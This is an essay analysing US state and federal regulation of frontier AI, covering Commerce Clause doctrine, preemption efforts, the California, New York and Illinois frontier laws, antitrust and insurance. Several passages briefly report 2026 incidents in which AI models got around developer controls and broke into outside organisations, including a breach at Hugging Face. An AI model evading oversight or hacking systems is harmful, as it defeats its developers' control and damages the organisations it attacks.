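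The Harvard Law Review essay argues that *Pataki* is out of date because companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. This argument works well for laws about how a chatbot treats residents but poorly for laws about training, because a company can't vary a finished training run by location. The company could use the same tools to withhold the model from the state, but Thierer would reply that no company can afford to abandon California.

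Courts also still accept commerce objections to internet laws. Fisher (2026), in *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*, reports that a court ruled against a Utah law requiring porn sites to keep their material from under-age users in the state, finding that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. The case concerned location checks, which the essay treats as routine.

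### The obstruction doctrine

After the pork decision, Frazier looked for a stronger legal basis. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that courts have long enforced a broader principle without naming it. Under this principle, a state law is unconstitutional if it closes off a national market, breaks up a subject that needs one national rule, or hinders an established federal undertaking.

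He finds all three ideas in a 1925 decision, *Buck v. Kuykendall*. Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, but Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court held that the state was suppressing competition under the guise of regulating its roads.

His best precedent for AI is a railway case, *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars when freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railways had to break up long trains on entering the state and reassemble them on leaving. Congress had set no limit on train length, but the Supreme Court struck the law down because it thought any limit had to be national.

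Frazier applies this reasoning to New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, and concludes that a developer cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and other states at once. Yet the duties he lists are to publish safety protocols, answer to a state oversight office and report incidents within 72 hours, and none of these governs how models are trained. A comparable railway law would require companies to publish their accident plans, which would not force trains to stop at the border.

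The reasoning applies to bills that states have proposed but not enacted. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability, outside audits and risk assessments before release. According to Frazier, the bill would have covered any company doing business in California, wherever the company developed its models.

A court would also have to decide whether an AI model is more like a railway or more like the goods a railway carries. In the pork case, the Supreme Court treated the old train and truck decisions as protecting the routes along which commerce travels. Frazier argues that those decisions were never only about transport, and that the internet and the power grid are the modern equivalents. That may be right about the networks, but a model that people reach over a network looks more like the goods, although one that thousands of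 other businesses build on resembles both.

He admits that each of the three tests rests on "a handful of cases". He also accepts that if a court strikes down a state law and Congress has no power to act, there is no rule at all. For frontier AI, Congress almost certainly has the power but has not used it. If a court struck down a state's AI safety law today, developers would therefore have no binding safety rules in that state. Anyone persuaded by the argument about spillovers from cyberattacks or pathogens would find that hard to accept. Thierer has a better route to the same end, since he wants Congress to act, and Congress can replace state rules without any new legal doctrine.

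### What the federal government has tried

Congress took up the idea first, in a mid-2025 budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without supplying a federal substitute. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, point out that this was unusual, because Congress has normally written a replacement when it has displaced state law on a new technology. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless Congress itself regulates the private actors in that field.

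President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging them, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify such laws and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the attorney general's January memo creating the task force named unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for suing.

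An executive order can't displace state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the federal regimes for airline fares and car emissions, where Congress chose one national rule. The task force has to win in court before any state's law changes.

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any state law, so the dispute is over whether the FTC has a scheme that Colorado's law conflicts with. The privacy group EPIC told the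 commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. The draft was still a proposal at the end of November.

These moves have not slowed the states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were regulating AI more than before.

### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether a state's frontier safety law violates the dormant Commerce Clause. The lawsuits so far concern other AI laws, and xAI brought the main ones.

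In Colorado the company did make the commerce argument. It said the law failed the *Pike* test and would apply to any system that affected even one Coloradan, wherever the developer had built it. The Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, but its own complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled. The department's choice may reflect the administration's campaign against diversity policies more than doubt about the commerce claim. Still, the department passed up an early chance to test the theory in its own task force's memo.

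California's training-data law is closer to the frontier statutes, since it requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, complaining about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and not on the Commerce Clause, so the ruling leaves the commerce question open. xAI has appealed. The ruling suggests that general claims about how developers work may not be enough to defeat a transparency law.

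xAI has brought a free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, and the Justice Department supports it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

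### What state laws cost

The most prominent estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) predicts that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Of this, $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts.

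The tax figure starts from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or $659 billion in that year. CCIA assumes that the gain builds up over a decade, totalling about $3.2 trillion, and that 17.3 per cent of this total is collected as tax. Its baseline includes none of the gain, so the calculation attributes all of it to preemption, as though AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws.

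CCIA defends this by arguing that without preemption most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. Even if that were so, some of them would still arrive by then. Penn Wharton also published its projection in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, so the projection is more naturally read as a forecast for a country in which states can regulate.

The $39 billion rests on a more modest assumption, that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20 per cent. CCIA multiplies that by a 15 per cent productivity gain from AI and by $1.3 trillion of contracts. If the same 20 per cent applied to the whole economy, and the gains rose in proportion to use, one sixth of the projected gain would depend on preemption, and the extra tax would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 per cent either. Another analysis by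 Wagener, the CCIA economist behind the estimate, put the total at up to $269 billion, which shows that the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

Other estimates start from actual laws, but not from frontier safety laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a model that extends Colorado's 2024 law to the whole country, building on a projection that it would cost Colorado 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. Colorado has since replaced that law. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* uses California's official assessment of its own rules, which is a sounder starting point, but those rules concern businesses that process personal data. These figures also leave out any benefits of the laws. For a rule on frontier training, the relevant figure would be the delay and expense it adds beyond what a federal rule would require anyway, and none of the estimates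 measures that.

### Whether the conflict has arrived

The number of state AI bills overstates the problem. Officials and lobbyists often cite the thousand or more introduced in a year, but the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that 136 of the 1,136 introduced in 2025 became law, and that only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for conflict and found that the feared chaos "has not materialized". Most of the 107 state AI laws passed in 2024 covered particular uses, such as sexual images or political advertising, which states have traditionally regulated. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers, and other states had declined to copy it. They thought the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development, because developers face very high fixed costs and sell much the same product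 everywhere. In effect, they accept Frazier's economic argument but do not share his alarm about existing laws.

Three states have passed frontier laws since then, and so far they have tended to converge. CSIS found that the American frontier bills all cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control, and that they define a catastrophe by similar thresholds of deaths and damage. A developer can meet duties this similar with one safety programme and some extra forms. If another state passed something like SB 1047, this would quickly change, because that law alone would affect training everywhere.

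Thierer thinks Congress should act before that happens. Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that Congress can wait, and cite Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food, which Congress replaced with a much weaker federal rule less than a month after the Vermont law took effect. But many experts thought the Vermont labels would mislead shoppers, and about half the states were considering similar rules, so the industry had a strong argument and a pressing reason to seek a deal.

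Car manufacturers opposed California's emissions limits, then asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own. In 1967 Congress barred other states from setting their own limits but let California seek permission to set stricter ones, and manufacturers adapted to two standards. A similar exemption would be less useful to a developer that trains one model for the whole country, because every model it sold in both markets would have to meet the stricter of the two training standards.

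## The case for letting states set the standards

If a developer applies California's safety rule to every model it sells, people in Ohio live under a rule that Californians chose. Frazier and Thierer object to this, but supporters of state standards count it as a benefit because, without a federal law, California's rule may be the only protection Ohioans get.

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". He blamed their failure on interests that profit when the industry has no rules, WTOP News reported. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) likewise describes California's law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

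Supporters add that a large state can impose its standards on developers unwilling to lose its customers, so it can address a spillover that Congress ignores. They also expect several regulators to notice dangers that a single one would miss.

The states have left room for Congress to take over. All three frontier laws let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is about as strict or stricter, once state officials approve it. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, but only if that standard also required outside audits.

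### What the three laws require

SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois cover the same companies. All three set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, count any later fine-tuning towards it, and apply as soon as a developer begins training. To be a large frontier developer, a company must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

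Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they test models for dangerous abilities, what precautions they take and how they keep thieves from copying unreleased models. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must follow their framework, review it every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

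Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. However, only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

The laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

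The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
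|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Registration with the state** | No | Every two years | Every year |
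| **Whistleblower protection in the act** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Since each developer writes its own framework, the laws mainly hold companies to their own promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a developer could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and still release something dangerous. The fines are also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one.

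The July breach at Hugging Face tested California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months. The law covers internal models such as the prototype that did most of the damage, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's models got around its controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they used deception and whether a hacking test falls within the exception. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models is broader on this point, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues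 (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

California is investigating anyway. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A state with an active attorney general can therefore investigate an incident even if the developer did not have to report it.

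### How the laws came to match

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She complained in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, adopted SB 53's thresholds and much of its wording.

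New York weakened its AI safety bill considerably to match California's law. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no such ban and sets fines a tenth as large. New York also dropped an earlier requirement for a third party to review each developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

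Illinois then adopted a similar requirement. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, and must publish the report with sensitive parts blacked out. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. Lawmakers postponed the audits and frameworks from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could act as an auditor after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, according to the Daily Herald.

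Law firms disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as "another unique state standard", largely because of its 72-hour deadline. Latham & Watkins expect that a developer already prepared for California and New York will not need to spend significantly more on Illinois for more than a year. That estimate is more relevant to the complaint about a patchwork, because a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

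The same model is spreading to other states. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. New York may go further. A bill introduced in its State Senate in May 2026 would require state officials to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, so developers could no longer comply by promising very little.

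### How one state's rule reaches the rest

A developer will obey a state's rule if the profit it makes there is larger than the cost of obeying. Suppose it makes a profit of $2 billion a year from American customers, 12 per cent of it, or $240 million, in California. California could then impose a rule costing $20 million without driving the company out, but California alone could not impose one costing $300 million. If California, New York and Illinois have 40 per cent of the market, as their lawmakers estimate, the company makes $800 million in the three states, and they could impose the $300 million rule together.

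A state's rule reaches other states only if developers find it easier to apply everywhere than in that state alone, as they do with changes to training and published safety plans. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models nationwide. OpenAI would prefer a federal law but has accepted much of this argument. In April 2026 one of its officials told an Illinois committee that the three states could help set a national direction by aligning their laws.

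Nobody has yet tested this leverage on a rule that developers would pay heavily to avoid. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without registering, but the fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The laws also required little that was new. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers may be complying because compliance is cheap. If so, we can learn little from their behaviour about how they would respond to months of compulsory testing.

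How much a state's rules help people elsewhere depends on what the rules require. Anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework that California makes a company publish. But incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California officials may share them with the federal government but do not have to, and the yearly public summaries will be anonymous. So a hospital in Ohio could remain exposed to a danger that California regulators know about.

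Market leverage is also weaker for models that a developer never sells. The New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would not cover a prototype that a company built and used entirely in a state without a frontier law, even if the prototype then attacked computers in New York. California could more easily apply its law to OpenAI's July prototype because the company has its headquarters there. Whether state standards cover an internal model therefore depends on where the developer chooses to work, which it can change.

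### What several regulators add

Three state offices will receive reports from the same developers. If each independently had a 50% chance of spotting a problem, at least one would spot it seven times out of eight. The real figure would be lower because the offices will read much the same documents, often written by the same company staff. An additional office helps more when its powers differ from the others'. For example, an Illinois auditor will have access to unredacted company documents and can check claims that California officials would have to take on trust or investigate themselves.

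States can also learn from one another. The expert group that advised Governor Newsom favoured this approach, writing in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that states can "pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization" (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Thierer's objection to treating states as laboratories is strong against rules on training, but disclosure rules make it easier to compare states. Illinois can find out whether audits reveal anything that California's reports miss, and every other state can read the results.

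*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, including federal policy. Most of that evidence is still to come. The first public summaries of incidents are not required until January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Until then, the argument for state experiments rests mostly on the general advantages of experimenting. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, supports compulsory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

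Opponents may ask whether state offices have the expertise to use what they learn. New York and Illinois will at least have a source of money for it, since their laws charge large developers for the cost of administration, but finding qualified people will be harder. Latham & Watkins warns that few firms have both the audit experience and the technical knowledge that Illinois requires, and state regulators will compete with developers for the same specialists.

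### Do states undercut one another?

The main objection to state standards is that states will weaken them to attract and keep business. For years this was a common argument for federal environmental law. The New York University law professor Richard Revesz challenged it in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992).

Revesz compared a state to a seller that offers firms a place to operate, which they pay for through taxes and the cost of obeying local rules. Competition between sellers of ordinary goods usually makes society better off, so anyone who thinks that competition between states makes it worse off has to explain why.

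Suppose a pollution rule is worth $6 million a year to a state's residents and costs a local factory $4 million, and the factory threatens to leave. The state can keep the rule, cut the factory's taxes by $4 million and still leave residents $2 million better off. If the rule is worth only $3 million to residents, the state should drop it. Competition leads to the right decision in both cases. A lax rule may simply reflect what residents prefer. Revesz drew on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which competing jurisdictions choose efficient taxes and pollution limits.

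He also doubted that federal standards could stop the competition. A state that could no longer offer lax pollution rules could offer lower taxes or weaker protection for workers instead. Congress would have to take over almost every kind of policy to prevent states from competing.

Critics replied that real states do not behave like the ones in the model. Oates and Schwab themselves showed that the result changes if a state has to tax business to pay for its services. Every new firm then brings in revenue, so the state has a reason to relax its pollution rules too far. Kirsten Engel argued in a 1997 article that states also misjudge the risk of losing industry. Many of the state officials she surveyed reported that this worry affected their environmental decisions, although research suggested that environmental rules had little influence on where firms went. If so, states gave up protection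 and got little in return. Peter Swire argued that companies facing a rule have a political advantage because they are usually better organised than the many people it protects. Revesz answered that companies can use the same advantage in Congress, and that many states had gone beyond federal environmental requirements.

The evidence on pollution supports Revesz more than his critics. John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) studied the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy, and found no general decline in environmental quality. David Konisky (2007) found that states adjusted their enforcement in response to one another, but not in the mainly downward pattern that a race to the bottom would produce. But both studies looked at states working under federal minimum standards, so they are weaker evidence of what states would do with no federal rule,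 which is the situation for frontier AI.

Revesz's defence of competition doesn't apply well to frontier safety, because it assumes the harm stays in the state that sets the rule. He accepted that pollution crossing state lines was a good reason for federal action.

It is also harder for states to undercut each other's rules on AI developers than on factories. A factory can escape a state's pollution rule by moving, but a developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin still has to obey California's rules on models it offers to Californians, so Texas gains little by advertising a laxer law. This is true of most of what the current laws require, but not of rules that depend on location, such as rules on internal models. A developer could still move offices and jobs out of a state to punish it for a rule.

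So far, frontier AI laws have spread. Even R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which criticizes the trend, describes AI mandates passing from state to state, with New York following California on frontier models. That is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom.

California's record is more ambiguous. Newsom opened his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his office cited the same figure when he signed SB 53 a year later. He said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were, but fear of losing those companies would also have given him good reason to veto it. SB 53 was a much weaker substitute, which an analysis by the California State Assembly called "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025)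 reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Lobbying could have had this effect even if no rival state offered a laxer law, although lobbyists can use the possibility that companies will leave as a threat.

### Why Colorado and Utah retreated

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Most of the people it protected lived in the state, so Revesz's argument fits it better than it would fit a frontier safety law.

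Colorado's leaders had doubts about the state's AI law long before the federal government intervened. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he said he was worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and would prefer a national approach. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Executive Order 14365, which criticised the law, came four months later, followed by lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement built around giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

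The dates suggest that Colorado gave up protections mainly because it worried about losing business, a worry that industry lobbying encouraged. The two influences are hard to separate because the lobbyists' main argument was about jobs. The lawsuits may have affected how much Colorado gave up, but the June deadline would have forced a decision without them. Revesz would see nothing wrong with the change if Coloradans cared more about the jobs than about the protections, but his critics would have a good example if a well-organised industry persuaded legislators to give up protections that residents valued more.

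Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The White House sent a letter opposing the bill, and Fiefia withdrew it in early 2026.

Federal pressure explains this better than competition with other states does. Utah is not home to any of the leading frontier developers, so it had few of their jobs to lose, and a state in that position has more reason to adopt too many rules than too few. The letter had no legal force, but it came from a Republican president to a state with a Republican legislature, and the executive order had already threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Lobbying may have played some part through the White House,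 and many bills fail without any letter. Still, R Street describes something similar in Florida, where lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill backed by the Republican governor, partly because it conflicted with the Trump administration's policy. Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws.

If this reading is right, Utah is poor evidence for a race to the bottom, but it is still a problem for supporters of state standards. They expect states to act where Congress has not, and the White House can discourage at least some states from doing so without setting any rule itself.

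Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. At a panel in December 2026 he opposed broad federal preemption and defended the states as "laboratories of democracy". But he would have states handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

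## The case for coordination without compulsion

Fiefia assumes catastrophic risks that cross state lines need a federal rule. Others accept that the spillovers are real but think states and companies should first try to agree on standards, and that Congress should compel them only if that fails.

### Why small groups can cooperate

The modern theory of collective-action problems owes most to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that each member of a large group gets too little of a common benefit to make contributing worthwhile. He made an exception for small groups, where one member's share may be big enough to make it worthwhile and everyone can see who isn't contributing.

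Suppose a test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon costs $30 million to develop and would save the industry $100 million by preventing accidents. With 50 equal developers, each would save $2 million, so nobody would pay for the test. With five, each would save $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but two could split the cost and each come out $5 million ahead. If one developer got half of the benefit, it would save $50 million and could sensibly pay for the whole test.

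Frontier AI has few enough developers for voluntary cooperation to work, but Olson also thought that small groups have more trouble cooperating when their members sell in the same market. A safety test is just as useful to a company if its rivals use it too, but a company that stays out of an agreement to slow down can take the customers that the members give up. Olson concluded that such agreements need almost everyone to join, which gives each holdout great bargaining power. His theory therefore gives more reason to expect voluntary cooperation on safety research than on the pace of development.

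### How states coordinate without Congress

Besides copying one another's laws, states set up common institutions, as Huq points out. The Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws for states to adopt, and every state is a member, although any of them could use the drafts without contributing. Nearly every jurisdiction has adopted its Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and other business transactions. The Multistate Tax Commission, which has 47 member states, writes rules for dividing the tax on companies that operate in several states. Cooperating on taxes is harder because states have money at stake. State attorneys general also coordinate lawsuits, so California's investigation of OpenAI could become a joint one if other states wanted to share the work.

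Nine northeastern states have gone further with the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a compact that limits carbon emissions from power plants. New York's governor proposed it in 2003, and it operates without authorisation from Congress. It is a useful precedent for AI because carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so the member states bear the costs and get almost none of the direct benefit. Huq suggests that the states' leaders joined anyway because many of their voters care about the environment, and voters worried about AI could have the same effect.

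A compact between California, New York and Illinois would need only those three states to agree. It could give them one office for incident reports and one team of experts, instead of three offices competing for the same people. Joining would be voluntary for the states, but developers would have to obey the compact's rules, so those who oppose compelling companies at all would object to it as much as to a state law.

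Huq admits that voluntary organisations of states can't bind their members, and that members may find it costly to detect or punish cheating. The Uniform Law Commission is therefore a better model for agreeing on a common incident form than for getting a reluctant state to adopt an expensive training rule.

### What developers share with one another

Companies can also coordinate directly. The main body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Felstead (2025) described it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and an agreement under which members share safety information, but it has published very little about how the sharing works.

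Felstead thinks direct agreements between laboratories could go deeper. Laboratories could test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial, or pool computing power for safety work. They could also promise to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's charter already contains a more drastic commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified.

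Information sharing should be the easiest kind of cooperation, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that companies don't always disclose problems promptly. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic did better, announcing on 30 July that a review of 141,000 test runs had found break-ins at three organisations, but this was nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Google may have told other Forum members privately, which would have helped them but not the public.

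### Why antitrust law may deter joint limits

Antitrust law can block agreements between rivals to compete less hard for the sake of safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

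*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could classify a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive probably wouldn't justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

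The table sets out how the law probably applies to different kinds of AI safety agreement. The exact terms would matter in every case.

| What the developers agree on | Likely treatment | What official guidance could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing attacks, weaknesses and defences | Usually lawful | Remove most of the doubt |
| Joint safety research and testing | Rule of reason | Approve a defined project |
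| Common safety standards for release | Rule of reason, with more risk if they exclude rivals | Set limits on how the standards are made |
| A joint limit on the pace of training or release | Possibly illegal per se | Little, without action by Congress |

Such guidance has a precedent in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful template for sharing model weaknesses and incident reports, but not for agreements about release dates or the speed of development. Companies planning a particular project can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division,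 has promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

Broader guidance has been missing since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on an update. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but Holland & Knight thinks it would only partly protect a slowdown.

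Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. A court may find it persuasive, but private companies and customers can still sue, and under antitrust law they can win three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

AI companies have therefore asked for an exemption, which would need an act of Congress. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading firms from competition. Some critics on the other side of politics agree. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026).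 Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for companies that won't share incident reports or test one another's models. It is a much better excuse for refusing to agree on a slowdown, which is also the kind of cooperation that competition makes hardest. This gives supporters of compulsion an argument, because if Congress required every developer to wait before training a more powerful model, the developers could comply without agreeing among themselves. A company can also slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, but it takes the risk that its rivals won't.

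### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can discipline developers without an agreement between them. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has good reason to prevent one. It can inspect developers' precautions, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst ones. But insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard.

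Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model that could cause a $300 billion accident. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. That reduction is worth an average of $300 million a year to society, so the developer ought to take the precaution. If insurance premiums match expected losses, whether it does depends on how it is insured.

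| | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Does it pay $200 million for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | $50 million | No |
| **Full insurance, with a lower premium for careful developers** | $300 million | Yes |
| **Full insurance, with the same premium for all** | Nothing | No |

The uninsured developer saves so little because it can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance corrects this only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution and sets the premium accordingly. If it can't, the developer has even less reason to be careful than without insurance.

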